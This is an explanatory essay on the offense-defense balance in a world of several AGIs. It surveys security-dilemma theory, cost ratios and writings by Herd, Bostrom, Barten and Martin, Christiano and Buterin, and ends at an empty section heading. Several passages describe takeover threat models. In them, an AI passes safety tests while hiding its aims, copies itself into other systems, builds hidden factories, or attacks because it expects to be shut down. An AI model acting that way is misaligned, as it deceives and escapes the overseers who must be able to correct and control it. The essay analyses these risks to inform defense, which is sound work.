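# The Offense-Defense Balance in a World of Many AGIs

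## What the offense-defense balance is and what a world of many AGIs means

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Political scientists use it to explain why states that would be content to leave each other alone sometimes fight. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to a hypothetical future with several artificial general intelligences (AGIs). An AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work and can plan and act on its own. The question is whether peace among several AGIs, with different owners or none, would depend on whether attacking is easier than defending.

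Suppose two rival states each run an AGI of about the same ability, and neither wants a war. Then one learns that the other has doubled the computing power behind its system. The extra computing power might be for drug research, for fixing vulnerabilities in the country's own networks, or for finding them in someone else's. The first state can wait until it knows more, or it can act now, by sabotage or by force, while the two are still about equal. Whether it can safely wait depends on what would happen to it if it assumed the extra computing power was harmless and was wrong.

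In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) put that fear at the center of his account of why states fail to cooperate. A state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, because it can wait to see what its rival does. If one attack would destroy it, it has to choose at the same time as its rival, without knowing what the rival will do. One of his examples is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to absorb even a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

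The same dispute arises over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Governments might again risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves quickly. The paper also gives reasons for doubt, since superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human or human organization in nearly every field, is still only a theoretical possibility, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's program.

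### The security dilemma and the four worlds

Neither state in the example has to be greedy for things to go wrong. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, which is known as the security dilemma. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the government intended. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI tools that detect flaws in software may also help attackers find and exploit them.

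Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, which together give four possible worlds. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when it is "easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own, and defense has it when holding territory is easier than advancing. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones.

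| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | World 1, "doubly dangerous." Arms races are likely, and a crisis creates pressure to strike first. Nearest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | World 2. The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can usually find policies that suit them all. Nearest case: most of history. |
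| **Observers can tell them apart** | World 3. No dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning by what they build. Hypothetical case: missile submarines facing very effective anti-submarine weapons. | World 4, "doubly stable." Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. Nearest case: Europe after 1900, if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

World 3 has no security dilemma, but it can still be dangerous. If the offensive advantage is large enough, even a state with no wish to expand may attack first to avoid being attacked. If the advantage is smaller, peaceful states can buy defensive forces and wait for warning of an attack.

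At the start of the twentieth century, Europe's weapons put it in World 4, but its governments acted as if they were in something close to World 1. Their leaders believed that whoever moved first would win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Nobody has fought a war with AGIs, so the owners of the first ones will have little more than beliefs about the balance.

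Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that advanced AI systems can mostly serve either attack or defense, and that how they are developed, deployed and controlled determines which use prevails. If so, an outsider who looks at a rival's AGI learns little about its purpose. That suggests AGI belongs in the upper row, where peace depends heavily on whether offense or defense has the advantage. The lower row is still possible, because what surrounds the system may indicate its purpose (hardened networks look different from a fleet of attack drones).

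### The balance as a ratio of costs

"Easier" is a loose word. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, proposed a ratio instead, which one can write as

R = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory) ÷ (cost of the forces the defender has deployed).

Critics doubt that anyone can measure R for real armies, but Glaser and Kaufmann think this difficulty is exaggerated. The definition is useful even with invented numbers.

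Suppose R is 3, which is close to an old rule of thumb for land war that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Lohn (2025) repeats this rule in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* but warns that it does not always hold. Now take two equal sides with 100 units of resources each. If one puts 34 units into defense, the other would need 102 to break through, which is more than it has. Both sides can do this at the same time, so both can be safe and still have 66 units left for other purposes.

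If one of them has 400 instead, the technology is the same and R is still 3, but the side with more resources wins because 400 is more than 300, even in a setting that would normally be called defense-dominant. R is a sort of exchange rate between attack and defense, so it is different from the distribution of power, which is how many resources each side has. An attacker wins when its resources are more than R times the defender's. Four equals who pool their forces against a fifth count as one rival with four times the fifth's resources, so we should be careful about applying results for two AGIs to a world of many.

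If R is one half, 50 units of attack overcome 100 units of defense. Two actors with 100 units each can overrun each other, and neither can protect itself, however it divides its budget, because holding off an attack of 100 units would take 200 units of defense.

The same number, R, determines whether an arms race dies out. Jervis reasoned that where defense has the advantage, a state can answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, and the rival can answer that with a smaller one still. If R is 3, a buildup of 90 calls for 30 in reply, then 10, then a little over 3, and the total approaches 135. If R is one half, the reply to 90 is 180, the reply to that is 360, and the buildups keep growing until one side runs out of money or attacks.

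### Several meanings under one name

The offense-defense balance is not only about cost. Jervis defines it by how easy conquest is, and separates two questions: whether a dollar of defense offsets a dollar of attack, and whether striking first is an advantage with the forces already in hand. The first question mainly affects arms races. The second matters in a crisis, when there is no time to buy more forces. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with AI and computer security, uses the term for how much one side must invest relative to the other to win. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance is about harm, which need not involve conquest: a shift toward defense makes harms less likely and less severe, and a shift toward offense does the reverse.

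These meanings can conflict. Suppose that two states keep their nuclear missiles in submarines that nobody can find. Offense has the advantage if we measure it by damage, since either state can destroy the other's cities and neither can protect its own. But neither state gains an advantage by striking first, because the other's submarines would survive and could retaliate, which is called a second-strike capability. Conquest is no easier either, since a state that tried to seize its rival's homeland would risk losing its own cities. Jervis therefore places this arrangement in World 4, the doubly stable and safest category in his table, provided that neither side believes in limited nuclear war, though he adds that violence below the nuclear level would remain a problem. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about these missiles and still disagree about whether to call them offensive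 or defensive.

Lohn extends the list to coercion and even to inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, and concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. That goes a little far, because one can ask about the meanings that matter in a particular case without settling the rest. The two states deciding whether to wait are concerned with how easy conquest is and how much of an advantage striking first gives, while a town whose water supply depends on badly protected computers is concerned with damage. But Lohn's caution does rule out the common inference that rivals with AGIs will go to war because AI makes some kind of harm easier. Corsi and colleagues add that a given AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another.

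### One power, several powers, and who holds the AGIs

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several AGIs, or several actors with AGIs, hold power that none of the others can remove. Its opposite is a singleton, one decision-making agency at the top of the world order. It could be an AI, a state, or a binding agreement among states.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chooses. A treaty could also produce a singleton, without anyone having had such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the ways people expect advanced AI to provide this advantage: new weapons of mass destruction, defenses good enough against retaliation to undermine mutual assured destruction, and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a very advanced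 system might give a decisive advantage over a rival with present-day AI but not over one that is only slightly behind.

The cost ratio, R, connects these definitions. If one actor attacks all the others combined, it needs more than three quarters of everyone's resources to win when R is 3, but only more than a third when R is one half. In the second case, two actors with half the resources each both have enough to win, so either could take everything by moving first. A multipolar world with a low R can therefore collapse into a singleton without anyone pulling ahead. This arithmetic assumes that R is the same for everybody. A better AI might well change that by inventing an attack that only its owner can make, so a lead in AI could improve an actor's R as well as increase its resources.

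"Many AGIs" can also describe very different arrangements. The theory fits best when a few states or firms each direct their own systems. These rivals know one another, have data centers in known locations, and each have something to lose.

It fits less well where the AGIs are in the hands of the public, for instance as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Possible attackers then include the criminals, terrorists, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders whom Lohn counts among the threats to computer networks. Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the party at risk. Wide access helps people protect themselves as well as do harm, but communities with poor connectivity or little technical knowledge may get few of the defensive benefits. A favorable ratio also does not protect people who neglect defense because, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*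 points out, an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

The least familiar case is a world in which the AIs act for themselves. Territory would then have to mean something like computers, electricity and money. An AI that can copy itself onto machines in many countries has no capital city to capture, which may make it hard to conquer and also hard to threaten. Whose aims the AIs serve also matters. People call an AI aligned when its aims match what its operators want or what humanity wants, but those can differ. AIs that faithfully serve hostile governments may fight as those governments would, and if AIs answer to nobody, they might keep the peace with one another on terms that are bad for people.

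There are four competing views of what a world of many AGIs would be like. The first is that offense wins, so many AGIs cannot coexist safely. The second is that defense can hold if defenders have enough capable systems. The third is that a single system will come to dominate and a lasting balance among equals will never arise. The fourth, which draws on military history, is that technology rarely decides contests between attackers and defenders.

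## The case that offense wins and many AGIs cannot coexist safely

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that disaster is likely with several AGIs even if people avoid the most obvious danger, which is failing to control them.

He expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of the people who run them, because such an AI looks easier to build than one that serves humanity's values and because people in charge of AGI projects like power. He also expects AI to improve fairly slowly, so the first AGI couldn't easily stop everyone else from building one, a step that writers on AI safety call a pivotal act. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. That might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and its owners might not dare to try. So AGIs spread, and with them the capacity for recursive self-improvement, in which each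 improved version of an AI designs a better one.

Herd thinks someone will eventually tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and that whoever drops all restraint first will probably win. The AGI could set up factories that build more factories, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and keep designing weapons until one was good enough. His list of possible attacks includes drone strikes on the people and data centers behind rival AGIs, deepfakes that set off a nuclear exchange, redirected asteroids, and making the sun explode. Nobody knows how to do the last, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

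Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma that a growing number of players play only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Because there is no second round, nobody can punish a betrayal later. The comparison is a little too strong, because an owner who would rather live in a lasting peace than rule what is left after a war has no reason to attack unless it fears that someone else will. Inspections and assurances can reduce that fear. But the more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one would rather rule.

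A commenter pointed out that if the first attack wins, it is a pivotal act, and Herd had said in the post that pivotal acts are hard. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. An early pivotal act would be bloody, so decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier, or until the worst AGI owner does it. This reply makes the argument consistent only if weapons improve faster than protection during the delay.

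Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* As Herd summarizes it, Byrnes mainly worries about an AGI that escapes control and attacks soon, before anyone has hardened society and its networks, above all by triggering a full nuclear exchange. Herd finds this less likely because he expects instruction-following to work. His own scenario doesn't require alignment to fail, but the attacker has to invent something, whereas Byrnes's escaped AGI can use weapons that already exist.

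### Why attacking might be easier

Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one opening. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) call this the many-to-one problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. Suppose a country has 100 systems, and losing any one of them would be disastrous. If each has an independent 99% chance of withstanding a determined attack, the chance that all 100 hold is only 37%. Raising each system's chance to 99.9% raises the combined chance to 90%, so defenders need extreme reliability just to be moderately safe.

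*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI that guards a house. The AI can't just wait for an attack, because another AI could cut off the power or burn out its processor with a laser. To be sure of protecting the house, it would have to watch and control much of the world outside, possibly all of it. Several AIs that reasoned this way would each need to control the same places, which is a severe form of the security dilemma.

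The arithmetic favors the defender when an attack takes many steps. An attacker that needs ten successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, gets through only 35% of the time, and any failure may expose it. Barten and Martin give a fictional example, LogiCore-7, an AI that runs logistics for a group of companies. It passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself in neighboring systems and breaks into warehouse controls. Unusual network traffic and computing use then reveal it, and its operators cut it off before it is strong enough to resist. The story isn't evidence about real systems, but defenders may well have time to respond between the first break-in and the final attack.

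Defenders also have to obey the law, so an AI that does what they want will normally obey it too. Barten and Martin consider several forms a defensive AI might take. One that worked for a private security company could do little outside its clients' own servers. A police AI could act only after someone broke the law, and only on its own state's territory. An army's AI could act abroad, but the other side might treat that as an act of war, and a secret service's AI would run the same risk if anyone discovered its operations. An AI that ignores the law can spread to every server it can break into and use stolen money to hire people. If it could take power legally, by persuasion alone, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

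Owners can be an obstacle too. Some might want their AI to take over because they believe it would run the world better, and others might not see it as a threat. Barten and Martin suggest that without the owner's consent, perhaps only an official police AI could step in, and only if the suspect AI was breaking the law.

How much this matters depends on who the rivals are. A law-abiding firm facing a criminal's AI has a real handicap, although it may also have money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. Legislatures could give defensive AIs more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might themselves threaten citizens. Between two hostile governments, most of the handicap disappears because neither has to wait for a court before defending itself.

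### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Destroying things may also be easier than protecting them. Herd remarks that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He imagines that nuclear weapons could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In this scenario, people would have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen, even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated windowpanes.

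His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

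Two of the vulnerabilities he describes apply to different worlds with many AGIs. The first arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people with apocalyptic motives could devastate civilization. This is the worry if the public has AGI. The technology needn't be extremely easy to use if a single incident is bad enough. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

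The other vulnerability can arise among actors with ordinary motives, and perhaps between only two of them. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time. The side that struck first would have survived mostly unharmed, or might have believed it would, and mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war. If AGIs made a first strike that safe, governments with ordinary aims would face the same pressure to strike first.

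Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, many AGIs need not destroy one another. Someone might invent affordable protection that removes the vulnerability, and Bostrom's main remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, might allow several AGIs to coexist safely. A pessimist can answer that a world authority strong enough to do this would already be a singleton.

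### How risk grows with the number of actors

Even if each owner of an AGI is very unlikely to attack, a large number of owners may make an attack likely. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives the standard formula. Let E be the number of actors who can end civilization and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilization survives y years is then

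(1 − P)^(E × y).

Sotos was mainly writing about biotechnology, but he adds that machine intelligences with the means to end civilization could count toward E.

If 50 actors each have a 0.5% chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack, the chance of getting through one year without an attack is 0.995^50, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe passes 50% before the end of the third year and reaches 92% after ten years. With only five actors, it would take ten years to reach 22%. If a million people had the means to attack, as they might with open-weight models, a yearly chance of one in four million each would produce the same 22% risk in one year.

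Some actors are more dangerous than others, which is easy to account for. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts an actor with ten times the ordinary chance as ten ordinary actors. If one of the 50 owners is such an actor, the group counts as 59 ordinary actors. A single reckless owner can therefore add more risk than several cautious ones.

The assumption of independence matters far more. Suppose all 50 would attack in exactly the same circumstances, such as one kind of worldwide crisis. Each still has a 0.5% chance of attacking per year, but the chance that any of them attacks is now also 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years instead of 92%.

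The actors' chances are linked because they all depend on the same offense-defense balance. Suppose there is an even chance that defenders can block every such attack, making P zero, and an even chance that they can't, making P 1%. The average is still 0.5%, but catastrophe within ten years is impossible in the first case and nearly certain in the second, so its overall probability is about 50%. When it is unclear which side has the advantage, the average risk therefore can't be compounded as if the 50 actors' risks were independent.

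P may also change with the number of actors. More rivals could mean more fear and more reasons to strike first. Another commenter on Herd's post used nuclear history to argue the opposite, saying that each additional nuclear power strengthens the natural alliance of everyone else against an aggressor. The formula accounts for neither effect.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, as Sotos says, because weapons, defenses, politics and access to technology all change. If each of the 50 actors' chance of attacking halved every year, the total risk would never rise above about 39%. But growth in the number of actors would raise the risk. Sotos calculates that growth of 1% a year reduces a median survival time of 600 years to about 190.

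The 0.5% figure is also hard to estimate. Sotos counts only two actors with the nuclear means to end civilization, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of using them, civilization would have about a 50% chance of surviving seventy years. The absence of a nuclear war so far therefore does little to distinguish that rate from a much lower one, and there is no comparable record for AGIs.

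The formula also assumes that any attack launched succeeds. E includes only those who can carry an attack through, and Sotos notes that better defenses reduce it. If defenses brought E to zero, the number of hostile owners wouldn't matter. So the calculation shows how quickly the danger adds up if there is some attack that nobody can stop, but it can't show that offense wins.

### Takeover through a single weak domain

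Barten and Martin look for such an attack in two scenarios. In the first, an AI becomes useful throughout the economy, and perhaps in government and the armed forces, while it hides its aims. It takes control of factories and other resources, and strikes only when it is strong enough to overwhelm human resistance, perhaps with engineered diseases or large numbers of robots. In the second, which they call a blitz, a much less capable AI attacks during or soon after its development. It might disable power grids and banks, or blackmail people into helping it. It might take this risk because it expects its developers to shut it down anyway, or because it misjudges its chances.

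They then estimate who has the advantage in each of several domains.

| Domain | Barten and Martin's estimate of the present balance | Some of what they think could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Whether creating a pathogen is faster than detecting it |
| Computer networks | Moderately favors offense | Whether mathematical checking of software works at large scale; how fast defenders adopt new tools |
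| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether truth tends to prevail |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear, depends on context | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Speed of detection and response; invention of new weapons |
| Economic resources | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs for a takeover; whether AIs collude |

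They call these assessments speculative, and no measurements support them. In the comments on Barten and Martin's post, Barten acknowledged that AI had helped write parts of it. The table is best read as a list of places to look for evidence.

Their most general claim, which they call the single domain theorem, is that if offense can beat defense in one domain, and victory there is sufficient for a takeover, then the whole defense fails, however strong it is elsewhere. This is true by definition, because "sufficient for takeover" means that nothing else could prevent one. It is also true that no takeover happens if defenders can hold every domain where victory would be sufficient. The dispute is over whether there is any domain where the attacker can win and where winning is enough for a takeover.

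Biology is the strongest candidate in their table, and they suggest that an extremely deadly pathogen might qualify. But killing many people is different from taking control, and an AI that depends on human workers to run its power stations could weaken itself by killing them. The threat to safe coexistence remains, because a pathogen that kills billions is a catastrophe even if nobody rules afterwards.

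Their other example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. That takes hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon, so defenders have several chances to stop it. It looks more like a chain of steps that ordinary layered defenses can break than a single weak domain.

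Barten and Martin conclude that the offense-defense balance is uncertain, and that a world with many such AIs might therefore face an existential threat even if people had solved alignment.

### Small attackers and hidden factories

Attackers usually have far fewer resources than the people they threaten. If a rogue AI or its owner has 1% of the world's resources and everyone else works together to stop it, the cost ratio, R, would have to be below about one hundredth for the attack to succeed. Even if R were one half, which heavily favors offense, the attacker would need almost 50 times the resources it has.

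Herd answers that an AI starting with 1% of resources could build self-replicating factories out of its rivals' sight and grow before it fights. If everyone else stood still, it would need fewer than six doublings to reach the required size. But its rivals would also have AGIs and factories, and if their resources doubled at the same pace, the attacker would never catch up. Herd's scenario therefore works best if the rivals hold back. They might, because most people would not want to turn the landscape over to weapons production on a suspicion. Herd thinks that the most vicious actors would win in the long term.

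A superintelligence might also win without catching up, by inventing a weapon that changes R in its favor. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with drones, one 50% smarter than the other, and asks how many more drones the less intelligent one would need to compensate. In some contests a small advantage in intelligence may outweigh a huge disadvantage in equipment, while in others the better-equipped side may reliably win. Nobody has the evidence to say which kind a conflict between AIs would resemble, but Tyre argues that the more it resembles the first kind, the more necessary it becomes for someone to act first and prevent rivals from arising.

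Hiding a factory may be harder than Herd suggests, since factories need energy and raw materials and give off heat. He considers worldwide surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners as one possible solution. He hopes encryption could protect people's privacy, but doesn't know whether it can. Surveillance might find a factory under a mountain, but it would have more trouble finding one far out in the solar system.

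Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AIs are. Commenting on Barten and Martin's post, Herd said that defenses like the ones they describe suit AGI but not a superintelligence that can strategize at a superhuman level, so they would add months or years of safety. After discussing his own post with its critics, he allowed that people could survive a world with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. His remaining hope is that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, agree on a worldwide moratorium, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

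## The case that defense can hold among many AGIs

Herd's scenario works best if the attacker grows while everyone else holds back. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to a similar assumption in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In one of its endings, an unaligned superintelligence releases a dozen engineered diseases in 2030 and kills almost everyone. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin notes that medicine has already cured cancer and aging in this ending, yet people's defenses have hardly improved. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

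The main hope for defense is that most of the world's AIs and resources will belong to people who don't want a catastrophe, so a hostile AI would have to overcome all of them.

### Copying a hostile AI's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines the argument from numbers in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and credits it to Jessica Taylor. "Stealing" here means copying. The term comes from game theory, where in some games the first player can use any strategy that would have worked for the second.

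1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control 99%.
2. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI.
3. Whatever the unaligned AI does to gain long-term influence, each group can do something equivalent. If it builds a profitable business, their AIs can build one too, and the money goes to people.
4. All 100 players are now in the same position, so on average each ends up with 1% of the influence, and people keep 99%.

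The third step is the strategy-stealing assumption. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence has to be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. The hostile 1% could equally be a human owner with an obedient AGI.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

| What could go wrong | How serious Christiano thinks it is |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AIs but not aligned ones | The most important failure |
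| Later generations have different values, so people today can't hold on to their influence | Much less worrying than other changes in values |
| Companies or bureaucracies pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| People need food, air and ecosystems, which an AI can threaten | Extreme protective measures would work and almost certainly won't be necessary |
| Someone manipulates the people an aligned AI serves | Possibly worse than physical threats, because isolation from other people is so costly |
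| Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | More important than the two dangers above, because it matters before AI is powerful |
| A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, but it could be a big deal |
| Reckless actors take risks that others won't | Probably minor |
| AIs with explicit goals form a more efficient coalition than people can | Probably not a big problem |
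| Influence over simulated civilizations turns out to matter | Strange, but no obvious reason for copying to fail |
| People spend on other things while the AI invests everything in the future | Probably a limited, one-time advantage for the AI |

Several of these failures involve threats or destruction, where copying is little use. If a hostile AI's best move is to release a plague, nobody benefits if the other AIs release plagues too. Christiano notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority because it can stop the minority from doing something bad, but its ability to do so depends on the offense-defense balance. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reason to think that an unaligned AI wouldn't take over just by competing for money and influence, but a much weaker reason to think that an attack would fail.

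Commenting on the post, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they could give their AI a broad instruction, such as acquiring influence they can use later, and let it judge which resources are worth having. This requires the AI to be aligned, the condition Christiano worries about most. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while researchers study how it might fail.

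### The 99-to-1 argument

The majority's size also helps if it has to stop an attack. As in the earlier example of a rogue AI, an attacker with 1% of the world's computing power has to achieve about 99 times as much with each unit of it as defenders who pool the rest. For an attacker with a share s of the total, the multiple is (1 − s) ÷ s, which is 19 for a 5% share and 4 for a 20% share. This is reassuring about a criminal group or an AI that has escaped onto a few rented computers, but less so about the largest company or government.

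The calculation assumes that every unit of defense counts against every attack. If only a fraction f of it counts, the attacker needs an advantage of just

f × (1 − s) ÷ s.

Suppose 99 owners have 1% each and protect only themselves. Now f is 1/99, and the attacker can beat any one of them if attack takes even slightly fewer resources than defense. If it captures its victim's computers intact, it has 2% against the next owner's 1%, so it can win even if attack takes almost twice the resources of defense. After nine such victories it has 10%, and can win even if attack takes almost ten times the resources. The other owners would benefit from helping the first victim, but some may prefer to see a rival weakened.

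Defenders who cooperate may still hold back most of their resources. If they devote only a tenth to defense, the advantage the attacker needs falls from 99 to about 10.

Because of the many-to-one problem, some defenses can be spread too thin even when everyone contributes. If 99 units of guards and concrete are divided evenly among 100 vital sites, each site gets less than one unit, while the attacker can send its whole unit to any of them. But once someone has written a repair for widely used software, every machine that runs the software can have it. The 99-to-1 argument is therefore strongest where defense consists of knowledge that is easy to copy, and weakest where it requires physical resources at each site. However, a flaw in the repair would also be copied to every machine that installs it.

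A deeper objection is that the 99% might not be on the defenders' side at all, in which case their advantage would work against people. Commenting on Buterin's essay, Abram Demski notes that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If those methods produced a hidden flaw, many of the supposed defenders might share it. Kokotajlo adds that securing France's power grid against hacking wouldn't be enough if misaligned AIs ran the American and Chinese economies and used them to build a robot army.

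### Why foresight doesn't make attacks free

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that a hostile AI could make up for its lack of resources by being smarter than a competent military. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and defenders can hide, spread out, and give up ground to gain time. He writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." An AGI that could simulate battles accurately might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but it would still suffer losses.

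If five routes through a defended line require 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 units of resources, an attacker that guesses needs 100 units on average. An attacker with perfect foresight needs only 60, but it still can't get through if it has 50.

Foresight is also less useful against a defender who acts at random. If a defender can guard only one of two bridges and tosses a coin to decide which, even the most intelligent attacker will choose the guarded one half the time, unless it can see where the guards went. Weisiger argues that competition teaches armies to be unpredictable, so a perfect intelligence would still lose fairly often. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had realized this sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI could have identified the plan with the best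 odds, but that plan could still have failed.

This protection works best when a failed attack brings heavy losses. An army that loses half its tanks may not be able to try again, but a hacker usually can. An attacker that gets three tries, with an even chance each time, succeeds at least once in 87.5% of cases. Weisiger accepts that computer networks would give AGI its best chance of greatly outperforming people. He thinks air-gapping critical systems, which means isolating them from networks, would still limit the damage because there is no reliable way around it. He may be too confident, since people carry devices and files across such gaps, and an AI could deceive or bribe one of them.

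Speed has limits as well. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger expects any successful AI weapon to become the enemy's main target, so its owner would have to keep replacing it, and production speed would limit what the AI could do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that an attacker trying to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike could never test the whole plan in advance, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random.

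All this applies best to AGIs of roughly human ability that face prepared armed forces. A superintelligence might find a sixth route that nobody knew about. Demski argues that its method would probably be better than any plan people can think of. Weisiger expects new weapons to provoke countermeasures, as they have in the past, but countermeasures only help if the first attack leaves time to develop them.

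### What Buterin wants to build

Weisiger's argument depends on well-prepared defenders, and most of society isn't prepared. Buterin proposed a program to change that in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks democratic and decentralized government does best where defense is easy, and he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, where it is hard.

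He would defend against disease with air filters, ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests that detect infection within hours, and sensors that detect unknown viruses. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, early quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease in which each case would have infected 15 people would infect fewer than one on average and die out. But the result depends on how many people take part. If patchy adoption lowered the three factors to 2, 1.5 and 1.2, each case would still infect about four people.

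Buterin also expects computer security to favor defense in the end, because developers can run the best bug-finding AI on their code before they release it, leaving attackers to look for flaws that the same kind of search missed. He would add mathematical proofs that critical code is correct, stronger barriers between programs, and chips that buyers can verify. Some bugs would remain, partly because it is hard to specify what people want a program to do. His main evidence is a decline in bug rates reported in a survey by an AI research tool, and he admits he is more optimistic than most experts.

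Buterin would have people resist manipulation with AIs that run on their own devices and work only for them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an assistant almost as capable. Equipping everyone would take too long, so he would prioritize decision makers such as politicians, civil servants and programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by asking why, if defensive AI keeps up, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

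For physical protection, Buterin prefers local authorities that use locally developed and open-source technology. That way, a hostile AI that took over one national system would not control everyone's defenses. He says the whole program fails if one AI controls all the local forces, can hack all their defenses at once, or can persuade people that they don't need defenses.

Buterin therefore thinks people can at least partly choose the offense-defense balance. He describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as a "knob" that people can turn. He is right that how hard an attack is depends on things people control, such as how many buildings have filters and how carefully developers write code. But that doesn't show that people can make attacks hard enough to stop a superintelligence.

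If he is right, some popular safety strategies become riskier. Racing to build one dominant, well-behaved AI would remove the other systems that could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Strict opposition to open-weight models could also leave defenders too far behind. Kokotajlo agrees on both points, although he expects offense to generally win in conflicts involving AI.

### Getting defenses in place in time

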